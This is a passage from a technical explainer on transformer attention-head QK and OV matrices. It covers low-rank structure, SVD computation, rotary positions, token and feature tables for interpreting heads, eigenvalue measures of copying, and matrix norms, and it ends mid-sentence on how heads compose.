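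Later work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic, applies the same idea to larger models. Holding the attention weights constant lets researchers trace how one feature influences another through the heads. The resulting graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did, so that explanation has to come from the QK matrix.

The two matrices are also useful when researchers describe a model in terms of features, which are directions that stand for recognizable properties of the text. In Anthropic's informal research notes *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes a head that attends to the previous token. Its OV matrix should turn a feature for some property X into a different feature meaning "the previous token had property X".

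### The rank limit and what it saves

In the smallest GPT-2, everything a head moves passes through 64 numbers. Every output of W_OV is a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, so the matrix has rank at most 64. The QK matrix has the same limit, because the score depends on the attended position only through the 64 entries of its key. You can also see the limit by writing the product as a sum of outer products, with one term for each interior dimension:

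$$W_OW_V=\sum_{k=1}^{64}(\text{column }k\text{ of }W_O)(\text{row }k\text{ of }W_V)$$

Each term raises the rank by at most one, which PyTorch's *inside the matrix* shows in an animation. The sum looks like an SVD, but neither the columns of W_O nor the rows of W_V need to be perpendicular, so large terms can cancel each other and the order of the terms has no meaning. A head may also use fewer than the 64 dimensions the limit allows on the text a model processes.

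Because of the rank limit, each head writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, and two heads can avoid interfering by writing to different subspaces. The 12 heads of one layer could exactly fill the 768 dimensions without overlapping. But the 144 heads across all 12 layers have 9,216 write dimensions in total, so heads in different layers have to share space.

A full 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while the two factors together have 98,304, a sixth as many. The reduction grows with the width of the stream. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions in its stream and 128 in each head. McCormick counts about 16 million multiplications to multiply one of its stream vectors by a merged matrix, compared with 1 million to multiply it by the two factors in turn.

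| Model | d_model | d_head | Full matrix | Two factors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 768 | 64 | 589,824 | 98,304 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 128 | 16,777,216 | 1,048,576 | 16 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 128 | 150,994,944 | 3,145,728 | 48 |

McCormick also suggests that the bottleneck encourages a head to pick out the most important features of its input. That is plausible, but the post includes no experiment to support it, and the savings would be reason enough for the design. Elhage and colleagues use the merged matrices to analyze heads, but warn that running a transformer with them would be "horribly inefficient", so the model runs on the factors.

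### How the 3Blue1Brown lesson presents it

In the attention lesson, Sanderson starts with the merged value map and then factors it. In his example, a head updates the vector for "creature" in the phrase "a fluffy blue creature". The value map takes the vector for "fluffy" and returns the change to add to the vector for "creature".

He then splits the map into two thin factors, which he calls "value down" and "value up". He warns that these names are not standard and advises viewers to keep thinking of the pair as one map. In most papers, "value matrix" means only the first factor, and the second is the head's block of the layer's output matrix. Each head in GPT-3 has four matrices of equal size, with about 6.3 million parameters in total. All the heads together have just under 58 billion, about a third of the model's parameters.

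In the video's description, as reproduced in digifella's *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026), Sanderson writes that he began to think of the value and output matrices as one low-rank map only after reading one of Anthropic's posts. He adds that the post made things much clearer to him than other sources had. The description also links to the 2021 circuits paper by Elhage and colleagues. Readers who followed the lesson therefore already know the OV matrix under another name. The QK matrix is probably newer to them, because the lesson treats queries and keys as separate vectors throughout.

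### Why one coordinate of a key has no meaning

Many different sets of factors give the same two products. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix B, and replace W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹. Every value vector changes from v to Bv, but the head's output stays the same:

$$(W_OB^{-1})(BW_V)=W_OW_V$$

For queries and keys, we can replace W_K with BW_K and W_Q with (B⁻¹)ᵀW_Q without changing the scores, because the transpose in the score turns (B⁻¹)ᵀ back into B⁻¹, which cancels B. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) have a score of 10. If B adds the key's second coordinate to its first, the key becomes (7, 4) and the query becomes (2, −1). The score is still 14 − 4 = 10, so the query's second coordinate has changed sign with no effect on the model.

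Two copies of a model could therefore have different queries, keys and values at every position and still give the same output for every text. If a researcher found that the twelfth entry of a key was large for verbs, rewriting the factors could spread that signal over all 64 entries. In another post, McCormick (2025) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who describe queries, keys and values as "intermediate results" in a computation with the two low-rank matrices.

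Normalization restricts changes of basis in the residual stream to rotations and reflections, but B can also stretch some directions more than others, so the length of a value vector is also unreliable. Some of Elhage and colleagues' diagrams multiply each attention weight by this length to show how much a head moves from each position. A change of basis inside the head could change those diagrams without changing the model's output. The length of W_OV x_j is a safer measure because it does not depend on B.

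The freedom to choose B also means that the two factors have more entries than they need to specify their product. They have 98,304 entries, but B accounts for 64² = 4,096 of those degrees of freedom, so the product has only 94,208 independent parameters. The product's singular values and its read and write directions don't depend on B, although the signs of the directions are arbitrary and directions that share a singular value can be chosen in more than one way.

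### Computing the SVD from small matrices

You could multiply out W_OV and decompose the full 768-by-768 matrix, but at least 704 of its singular values would be zero. A cheaper method starts with the QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix as QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is a small square matrix with zeros below its diagonal. Apply it to W_O and to the transpose of W_V:

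$$W_O=Q_1R_1,\qquad W_V^T=Q_2R_2,\qquad W_{OV}=Q_1\,(R_1R_2^T)\,Q_2^T$$

The matrix in the middle is only 64 by 64. If its SVD is ŨΣṼᵀ, then

$$W_{OV}=(Q_1\tilde U)\,\Sigma\,(Q_2\tilde V)^T$$

Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of Q₁Ũ and Q₂Ṽ are still perpendicular and of length 1, which makes this an SVD of W_OV. *Fast QR decomposition of HODLR matrices* (2018), a paper on numerical methods for large matrices with low-rank blocks, uses the same steps to recompress a block. The time for a full SVD grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's size, so the SVD itself takes about 1,700 times less computation for a 64-by-64 matrix than for a 768-by-768 one.

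For a small example, take a head with two interior dimensions. Let the columns of W_O be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the rows of W_V be (2, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0). The columns of W_O are already perpendicular and of length 1, so R₁ is the identity. The columns of Q₂ are the first two coordinate axes, and the small matrix is

$$R_1R_2^T=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\3&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The singular values of W_OV are 4 and 1. The first term of its SVD reads along (2, 1, 0) and writes along (0, 1, 2), both scaled to length 1. W_OV sends (2, 1, 0) to (0, 4, 8), which is 4 times (0, 1, 2), as expected. The rows of W_V have lengths of 2 and about 3.6, and neither points along a read direction, so you would not find the strongest direction by looking at the head's interior coordinates one at a time.

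TransformerLens, a Python library for studying language models, uses a different method. According to its source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), it computes an SVD of each factor, combines the inner parts into one small matrix, and decomposes that matrix. It can also rewrite the factors as U√Σ and √ΣVᵀ, which splits each singular value evenly between them.

Eigenvalues have an even simpler shortcut. For factors A and B, the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because if BAv = λv, then AB(Av) = λ(Av). The 64-by-64 product W_V W_O therefore gives the nonzero eigenvalues of W_OV. This doesn't work for singular values. In the first toy head, W_V W_O is the single number 0, which is the correct eigenvalue of W_OV, but W_OV has a singular value of 2. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly swapped factors in their software when computing a matrix norm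 that depends on singular values, and later published a corrected version of the one diagram affected.

Differing conventions are another source of errors. *Induction heads illustrated* warns that TransformerLens multiplies vectors by weight matrices on the right, whereas the 2021 paper puts the matrices on the left. *Formulation*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), remarks that the row-vector notation in a widely used primer is confusing for mathematicians. With row vectors, the QK matrix is W_Q W_Kᵀ and the OV matrix is W_V W_O, whose read directions are the columns of U instead of V.

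### Normalization and constant offsets

A head in GPT-2 reads the stream only after layer normalization. Subtracting the average entry and multiplying by the learned gains are both fixed linear maps, so an analyst can fold them into W_Q, W_K and W_V. If the first toy head has a gain of 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others, W_V changes from [1 0 0] to [4/3 −2/3 −2/3]. The last two entries are no longer zero because the average depends on all three coordinates.

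Layer normalization also divides each stream vector by the standard deviation of its entries. An analyst cannot fold the division into the weight matrices, because the standard deviation differs from one vector to the next. For the OV matrix, the division changes the length of each message but not its direction. For the QK matrix, it divides each score by the standard deviations at both positions, so it can change which position gets the most attention. Elhage and colleagues note that the division also makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

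Many models also add constant offsets, called biases. With a value offset b_V, the head adds W_O b_V at every position, whatever it attends to, because the attention weights sum to 1. Offsets on queries and keys expand the score into four terms. Softmax ignores anything that is the same for all of a query's scores, which leaves

$$x_i^TW_{QK}\,x_j+b_Q^TW_Kx_j$$

The extra term makes some positions receive more attention from every query, and the key offset b_K has no effect. To keep the formulas short, Elhage et al. and Loftus et al. treat offsets as part of the weights by giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

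### Rotary positions

The smallest GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream before the first layer, so W_QK reads positions in the same way as other information. Many newer models use rotary positions instead. They group the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

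$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^T\,W_Q^T\,R_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j$$

The head therefore has a different QK matrix for each distance, and W_QᵀW_K without any rotation describes only distance 0. Each matrix still has rank at most d_head. For example, suppose a head rotates a two-entry query and key by a quarter turn per position, and both are (1, 0) before rotation. The score is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1, and −1 at distance 2.

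Rotary position embeddings also restrict the change of basis B for queries and keys. B has to commute with the rotations, so if each pair of coordinates turns at its own speed, B can only rotate and scale within each pair. Each pair then has a fixed speed of rotation, although neither of its coordinates means anything alone. Values are not rotated, so the OV matrix is the same at every distance between tokens.

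*attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* shows how distance affects trained heads in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It compares the query and key of the same approximate average stream vector at various distances. One head appeared to attend mostly to the previous token, while the other heads' scores fell more slowly with distance. The paper's tables of matching features leave out rotary positions, so they may not describe how the heads match features at longer distances.

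### Keys and values shared between heads

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache takes up a lot of memory, so in many newer models several heads share the same W_K and W_V. Each head still has its own W_Q and W_O, and so its own QK and OV matrices. But the OV matrices of heads that share a W_V all read from the same subspace and differ only in what they write. If an analyst finds that two such heads read the same directions, that is a result of the architecture, not evidence that training made the heads similar.

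Another way to save memory is latent attention, in which the model compresses each token into one short vector, stores only that vector, and reconstructs separate keys and values from it for every head, as the company Fin explains on its research blog. The large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 compress a 7,168-dimensional stream to 512 dimensions for keys and values and to 1,536 for queries, according to a later post by McCormick (2025). All the heads in a layer must therefore read their values from the same 512-dimensional subspace. McCormick points out that the output side has no such shared bottleneck, so the heads can still write to different parts of the stream.

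*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which all the heads in a layer share one full-rank projection for keys and values, and each head adds its own low-rank correction. In models with 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters, this design reached a lower test loss than standard attention, shared keys and values, or latent attention, and it used about half the cache of standard attention. The value matrices of any two heads in such a layer differ by a low-rank matrix, whose SVD shows which input directions the two heads treat differently.

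## What do products with the embedding and unembedding reveal?

The rows and columns of W_OV and W_QK correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no fixed meaning. Multiplying a head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding gives tables with one row and one column per token, so you can look up what the head does with "keep" or "Paris". In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, these tables describe almost everything the model computes.

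### The direct path

The simplest case is a model with no layers. It multiplies the current token's column of W_E by W_U, so its logits are a column of the product W_U W_E. Because these logits depend only on the current token, the best the model can do is learn bigram statistics, which describe how often each token immediately follows another.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the best W_U W_E approximates the logarithms of these frequencies. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time and another token follows it 1% of the time. The ideal entries in the column for "Barack" are log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and log 0.01 ≈ −4.61, and softmax turns them back into 0.9 and 0.01. The approximation cannot be perfect, because W_U W_E has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens but a rank of at most 768.

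Larger models contain the same term. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there, so the token's embedding also reaches the unembedding directly. This *direct path* can only contribute bigram statistics, because it moves no information between positions. In Elhage and colleagues' models, it often seemed to supply the bigrams that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

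If W_U undid W_E, as the name "unembedding" suggests, the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself. GPT-2's direct path is closer to this than is desirable because the model uses the same weights for both matrices, with W_U = W_Eᵀ. The product W_EᵀW_E is symmetric, so the direct path raises the logit of "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as that of "Obama" after "Barack", and the other layers have to correct this.

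### Expanding a head into two tables

Write t_j for the token at position j as a column with a 1 in that token's row and zeros elsewhere, so that x_j = W_E t_j. In a model with one attention layer, the logits at position i are

$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\bigr)\,t_j$$

where h runs over the heads. The attention weights A come from the scores t_iᵀ(W_EᵀW_QK W_E)t_j, divided by √d_head as before. The two products in parentheses are the *expanded OV matrix* and the *expanded QK matrix*. An entry of the expanded OV matrix is the amount by which one token, if it gets all of the head's attention, raises the logit of another. An entry of the expanded QK matrix is the score that one token gives another.

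This formula is nearly exact for Elhage and colleagues' models. They have no MLPs, and they add positional information only to the queries and keys, so the values depend only on the token. The final normalization still rescales the logits.

The first toy head from the previous section reads the first coordinate, doubles it and writes it into the second. Give it a vocabulary of three tokens, let W_E be the identity, and let W_U swap the first two coordinates. Then

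$$W_UW_{OV}W_E=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

If the head attends to token one, it raises that token's logit by 2. The expanded QK matrix equals W_QK, and its only nonzero entry is a score of 1 from token two to token three.

In the text "one two", both scores at the second position are 0, so the head splits its attention evenly and adds 1 to the logit of token one. The direct path adds another 1, because W_U W_E sends token two to token one.

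For a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries and fills 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Its rank is at most d_head, which is 64 here. An analyst can therefore store the expanded OV matrix as two factors, W_U W_O and W_V W_E, which together have 6.4 million entries, and compute any single entry of the full matrix as a dot product of two vectors of length 64.

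A matrix of rank 64 can copy many more than 64 tokens if the copying is allowed to be imprecise. For example, eight tokens can be represented by unit vectors spaced equally around a circle, and each entry of an 8×8 matrix can be the dot product of two tokens' vectors. This matrix has rank 2, but each token raises its own logit by 1, its two neighbors' logits by about 0.71, and no others. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained heads, where an attended token raised its own logit most and the logits of similar tokens less.

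### Rules with three tokens

Together, the expanded QK and OV matrices describe how an earlier token, the source, affects the prediction of the next token. The source's column in the QK matrix shows which current tokens attend to it strongly, and its column in the OV matrix shows which next tokens it promotes when attended to. Each combination of source, current token and next token gives a rule of the form "source … current token, next token", which Elhage and colleagues call a *skip-trigram*.

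Many of the rules copy the source token. Some of these handle a quirk of tokenization. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but directly after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" attends to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and predicts "alph". Other rules store facts. For example, "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely, as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

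A head chooses where to look with one table and what to write with the other, and this causes predictable mistakes. Suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.25, and that the OV entries for "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 6 for "bay". Multiplying each weight by each entry gives these additions to the logits:

| After "keep …" | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2 | 3 |
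| "at" | 1 | 1.5 |

The head correctly raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". For a fixed source, the table is an outer product of attention weights and OV entries, so it has rank 1. A table with positive numbers for the two real phrases and zeros for the other two has rank 2, so no single head can produce it. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained heads, though they did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance.

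The full model may not make the errors that a single head is forced to make, because its other parts can compensate. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in" in every context, since "in bay" is always rare. A second head can also help. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an earlier two-head toy model in which the second head cancels the first one's output when the source token is the wrong one.

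### Why the rules are not independent

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so raising one source's score reduces the weight on the others. If we insert token three in the toy model to get "one three two", the scores at the last position are 0, 1 and 0, and the weight on token one falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. The head then adds about 0.42 to the logit of token one, down from 1. Token three has no effect of its own in the OV table, but adding it more than halves the effect of token one.

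A model can use this competition to compute things that no list of independent rules can. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the last letter. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D raise T relative to F when the current letter is Q. The first and last texts require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d must be positive. The middle two require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same total must be negative, which is a contradiction. A fixed preference after Q, from the direct path, does not help, because it adds the same amount to all four sums.

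Two heads can solve the problem. When B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second letter and raises T for C and F for D. The other head does the same with A in place of B and the outputs reversed. In each head, one letter prevents the other from affecting the output, and you can't see this from a single entry in either table.

A large QK entry matters only if it is large relative to the others in its row, because adding the same constant to every entry in a row doesn't change the softmax output. Elhage and colleagues note that entries can't be compared between different current tokens, and that no way of normalizing them is clearly right.

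A table of token pairs also doesn't show a head's preference for certain relative positions. A few heads in their one-layer models mainly had such preferences, for example for the previous token. Heads can also combine this behavior with other behavior. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that a head that contributes to previous-token behavior gives only around 60% of its attention to the previous position.

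### Eigenvalues as a measure of copying

Eigenvectors describe W_OV badly if the head reads along one set of directions and writes along another. The inputs and outputs of the expanded OV matrix, however, are both lists with one number per token, in the same order, so it makes sense to ask whether the matrix maps a vector to a multiple of itself.

An eigenvector of this matrix is a weighted set of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to the set raises the logits of the same set. For example, take the tokens "he", "him", "she" and "her", and suppose that attending to any one of them raises the logits of both tokens of its own gender by 1 and lowers the other two by 1. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The head copies gender rather than the exact word, since attending to "he" raises the logits of "he" and "him" equally. Elhage and colleagues report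 similar heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. A convenient summary of how far a head departs from this is

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads indicated significant copying. Reading through the largest entries of the tables gave the same impression.

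They also warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. Eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and then a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues although some tokens lower their own logits. A two-token example is

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2\\4&5\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so the summary above gives it a perfect score of 1, even though token one lowers its own logit by 1 and raises token two's by 4. The eigenvectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) are only about 18 degrees apart.

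The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 5 = 4. Positive eigenvalues therefore mean that tokens raise their own logits on average, though a particular token may not. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal directly, and considered counting how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other token's. They thought none of these measures fully captures what people mean by copying, but the measures agreed for the heads they studied.

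### A 64-by-64 calculation

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. But the expanded OV matrix is a product of two thin factors, and reversing their order preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, as the previous section showed:

$$(W_UW_O)(W_VW_E)\quad\longrightarrow\quad(W_VW_E)(W_UW_O)$$

The product on the right is only 64 by 64. All the other eigenvalues of the large matrix, at least 49,936 of them, are zero. Working with the small matrix takes several hundred million times less computation.

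In the toy model, W_V W_E is [1 0 0] and W_U W_O is the column (2, 0, 0), so the small matrix is the single number 2. This is the only nonzero eigenvalue of the expanded matrix, and its eigenvector is token one. W_OV has only zero eigenvalues, so an analyst who computed only those would miss that the head copies token one.

The difference comes from W_E W_U, the product in the middle of the small matrix. In the toy model, this product is a swap. If it were a positive multiple of the identity, the eigenvalues of W_OV would be enough to detect copying, because the expanded matrix would have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a common factor.

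In Anthropic's 2025 notes, Olah restates the copying measure in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X, "this token is present", into a different feature, say(X), that makes the model output the token. The embedding approximates the X features in very early layers, and the unembedding provides the say(X) features in very late ones. In the toy model, "token one is present" is the first axis of the stream and "say token one" is the second. Olah adds that using the two matrices this way is reasonable, especially in small models, where a head is never far from the embedding or the unembedding.

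### Reading larger models through their vocabulary

The 2021 results come from attention-only models with at most two layers. In a standard transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, and a head in the tenth layer reads a residual stream that nine earlier layers have changed. You can still compute the head's expanded matrices, but they describe only how the head would act on raw embeddings and how its output would affect the logits if it went straight to the unembedding.

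In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected the attention matrices and MLP weights of GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 384 heads) onto the vocabulary. To justify the method, they start from an exact identity. If W_E has full rank, it has a right inverse E′, a matrix for which W_E E′ is the identity. You can therefore turn any stream vector into one score per token and recover the vector exactly from those scores. Inserting this round trip on both sides of W_QK or W_OV rewrites the head's computation entirely in terms of tokens.

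In practice they replaced the exact inverse with W_Eᵀ. A person can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top entries represented the vector poorly with the standard exact inverse but reasonably well with the transpose. In GPT-2, W_U equals W_Eᵀ, so the result for the OV matrix is the same W_U W_OV W_E as in the 2021 paper.

Dar and colleagues list the 50 token pairs with the largest entries for a few hand-picked heads. Different heads show patterns of gender, geography, spelling and parts of words. In the MLPs, the examples are pairs of a read direction and a write direction whose top-100 token lists overlap by at least 15%, a condition that only about 5% of all pairs meet. These lists show that some weights are readable in terms of tokens, but not that most are.

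Their other tests depend less on which examples are selected. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 movie reviews and compared the top tokens of the most active weight vectors with the top tokens of the stream at the same layer. The overlap was higher than with a randomly chosen stream vector. They also compared two copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starts. After projection to tokens, each layer of one copy tended to match the same layer of the other. Without projection, the matches looked random. You would expect this if the two copies use different coordinates for similar computations.

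Dar and colleagues had less success with a more ambitious test. They used the embedding matrices of two GPT-2 models to translate one model's residual stream into the other's, without training the translation, and fed the result to layers already trained to classify movie reviews. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the rest did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, give the strongest evidence for token tables in large models. They looked for 20 relations, such as country to capital, in the expanded OV matrices of six models, up to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so each of its matrices has about 17 billion entries. They classified a head as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the top few tokens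 in the table for at least 15% of the relation's pairs.

They then checked these scores by running the models. On prompts such as "This is a document about England", they compared the table's score for each head in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the head's actual output. The correlation was 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for capitals and 0.73 for copying in general, but only 0.36 for the last letter of a word. Low values like this suggest that some heads do different things in different contexts.

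Elhelo and Geva also switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 of them, and compared this with switching off randomly chosen heads. The accuracies for Pythia 12B, an open model, include these:

| Relation | All heads on | Relation heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
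| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Switching off the capital heads barely changed accuracy on other relations, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. The heads for comparative adjectives were less specialized, and switching them off lowered accuracy on other relations from 0.92 to 0.63. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models. Overall, the tables are good at finding heads that matter for a relation, even in deep models with MLPs.

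Tokens with long embeddings tend to produce large entries throughout a table, so the largest entries don't always show what a head mainly does. Elhelo and Geva instead rank tokens by how much W_OV stretches their embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the two methods pick almost entirely different token pairs. Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the mappings of the most stretched tokens and asked it to describe any pattern. GPT-4o reported one for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, but only for 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

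The weak results in early layers fit Olah's account, since the outputs of those heads pass through many more layers before reaching the unembedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the main limitation of reading weights or activations through the vocabulary. The method assumes intermediate vectors use the same directions as the output. This is often roughly true of the residual stream, but less so in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. Elhelo and Geva's tables also leave out the QK matrix, so they show what a head would write but not when it would attend.

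### From tokens to learned features

More recent work keeps the two tables but replaces the tokens with features. Researchers usually find the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If d_j and d_k are two directions from the dictionary, d_jᵀW_QK d_k is their entry in a feature-by-feature QK table. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* builds such tables from a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

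*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well skip-trigram-like rules describe every head of the smallest GPT-2. The rules predict whether a feature of the head's output is active, given one feature at an earlier position and one at the current position. About 100 rules described most output features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all.

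Friedman and colleagues also found the competition for attention that the toy model shows. One output feature in the first layer responds to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses the feature. More than a quarter of the features had such a suppressor. When the researchers added suppressing words to the start of a text, the feature's activation fell, and it fell further with each added copy. An analyst who looks only at the texts that activate a feature would rarely notice this, because those texts lack the suppressing word.

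A 2025 Anthropic article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains attention scores through pairs of features and adds these explanations to graphs of how a model reaches an answer. In another update in the Thread, researchers examined how many OV dimensions each attention behavior uses. They thought behaviors might fall into two groups, with skip-trigrams using one dimension and copying large amounts of information using many, but they found a continuous range. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts, each for a recognizable property such as a word's category, so that an analyst can examine a few subspaces instead of billions of token pairs.

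## How do matrix norms show whether one head reads what another wrote?

In a model with several layers, a head's input includes token embeddings and whatever earlier heads have added to the residual stream. To find out how strongly a head can respond to a particular earlier head, an analyst can multiply the two heads' matrices and compute the product's *norm*, a single number that measures the size of a matrix.

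### Three norms

Three common norms are simple functions of the singular values:

$$\|M\|_2=s_1,\qquad \|M\|_F=\sqrt{s_1^2+\dots+s_r^2},\qquad \|M\|_*=s_1+\dots+s_r$$

The *spectral norm* ‖M‖₂ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. The *Frobenius norm* ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the *nuclear norm* ‖M‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has singular values 10 and 5, so its spectral norm is 10, its Frobenius norm is about 11.18 and its nuclear norm is 15.

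You can also compute the Frobenius norm from the entries of M, without an SVD. The squared entries sum to 36 + 64 + 16 + 9 = 125, the square of the norm, which matches 10² + 5² from the singular values. The two sums always agree because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix on either side preserves the sum of squared entries, so M and Σ have the same sum.

Spreading a matrix's strength over more directions affects the Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms differently. If the singular values are 10 and 0, all three norms are 10. If they are 7.07 and 7.07, the Frobenius norm is still 10, but the spectral norm falls to 7.07 and the nuclear norm rises to 14.14.

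The squared Frobenius norm also gives the average squared length of a matrix's output for evenly spread inputs, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) explain in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, with an average squared component of 1 along each, this average is ‖M‖_F², or 125 in the example.

### The best approximation of a given rank

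If you keep only the first k terms of the SVD of M, you get a matrix M_k of rank k. By the *Eckart–Young theorem*, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to M in either the spectral norm or the Frobenius norm. The error M − M_k consists of the dropped terms, so its singular values are s_{k+1}, s_{k+2} and so on.

A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 1 has a squared Frobenius norm of 100 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 127. The first two terms of its SVD keep 125/127 of this, or about 98%, and leave a spectral error of 1 and a Frobenius error of about 1.41. The first term alone keeps only 79% and leaves a spectral error of 5.

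The proof for the spectral norm compares dimensions. Let B be any matrix of rank at most k. The first k + 1 read directions of M span a space of k + 1 dimensions, but the outputs of B span at most k, so B must send some unit vector w in that space to zero. The error M − B therefore sends w to Mw, which has length at least s_{k+1} because M stretches every unit vector in the space by at least that much. So the spectral norm of M − B is at least s_{k+1}, and M_k achieves this minimum.

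The Frobenius case follows from applying this result once for each singular value of the error. Let E = M − B, and let E′ be the sum of the first i − 1 terms of the SVD of E. The matrix B + E′ has rank at most k + i − 1, so its spectral distance from M is at least s_{k+i}. That distance is the spectral norm of E − E′, which equals the i-th singular value of E. Each singular value of E is therefore at least as large as the matching singular value of M − M_k, and so the sum of their squares, which is the squared Frobenius norm, is also at least as large.

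A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 4, but it is approximately a rank-2 matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, the architecture limits the exact rank of W_OV to at most 64, but whether a matrix of lower rank would approximate it well depends on the trained weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the rank of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for every head in that model. The rank was always 64, although a few singular values were close to zero.

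Exact rank counts a tiny singular value as much as a huge one, whereas the *effective rank* takes their relative sizes into account. It is calculated by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them, taking the entropy of the resulting fractions, and raising e to that power. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 5, 1 and 1 give about 2.7. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports that the effective ranks of trained head matrices are often far below the limit.

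A small approximation error, as measured by a matrix norm, does not guarantee a small effect on the model. Suppose a stream vector has a component of 2 along the first read direction and 50 along the third. If the first singular value is 10 and the third is 1, the first term writes a vector of length 20 and the third writes one of length 50. The two-term approximation would drop the third term.

### From two heads to one score

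Write the stream vector that a later head reads at position i as x_i = y_i + W_OV a_i. Here W_OV belongs to one earlier head, a_i is the weighted average of the vectors that this head attended to, and y_i is everything else in the stream. Substituting this into the later head's attention score gives four terms:

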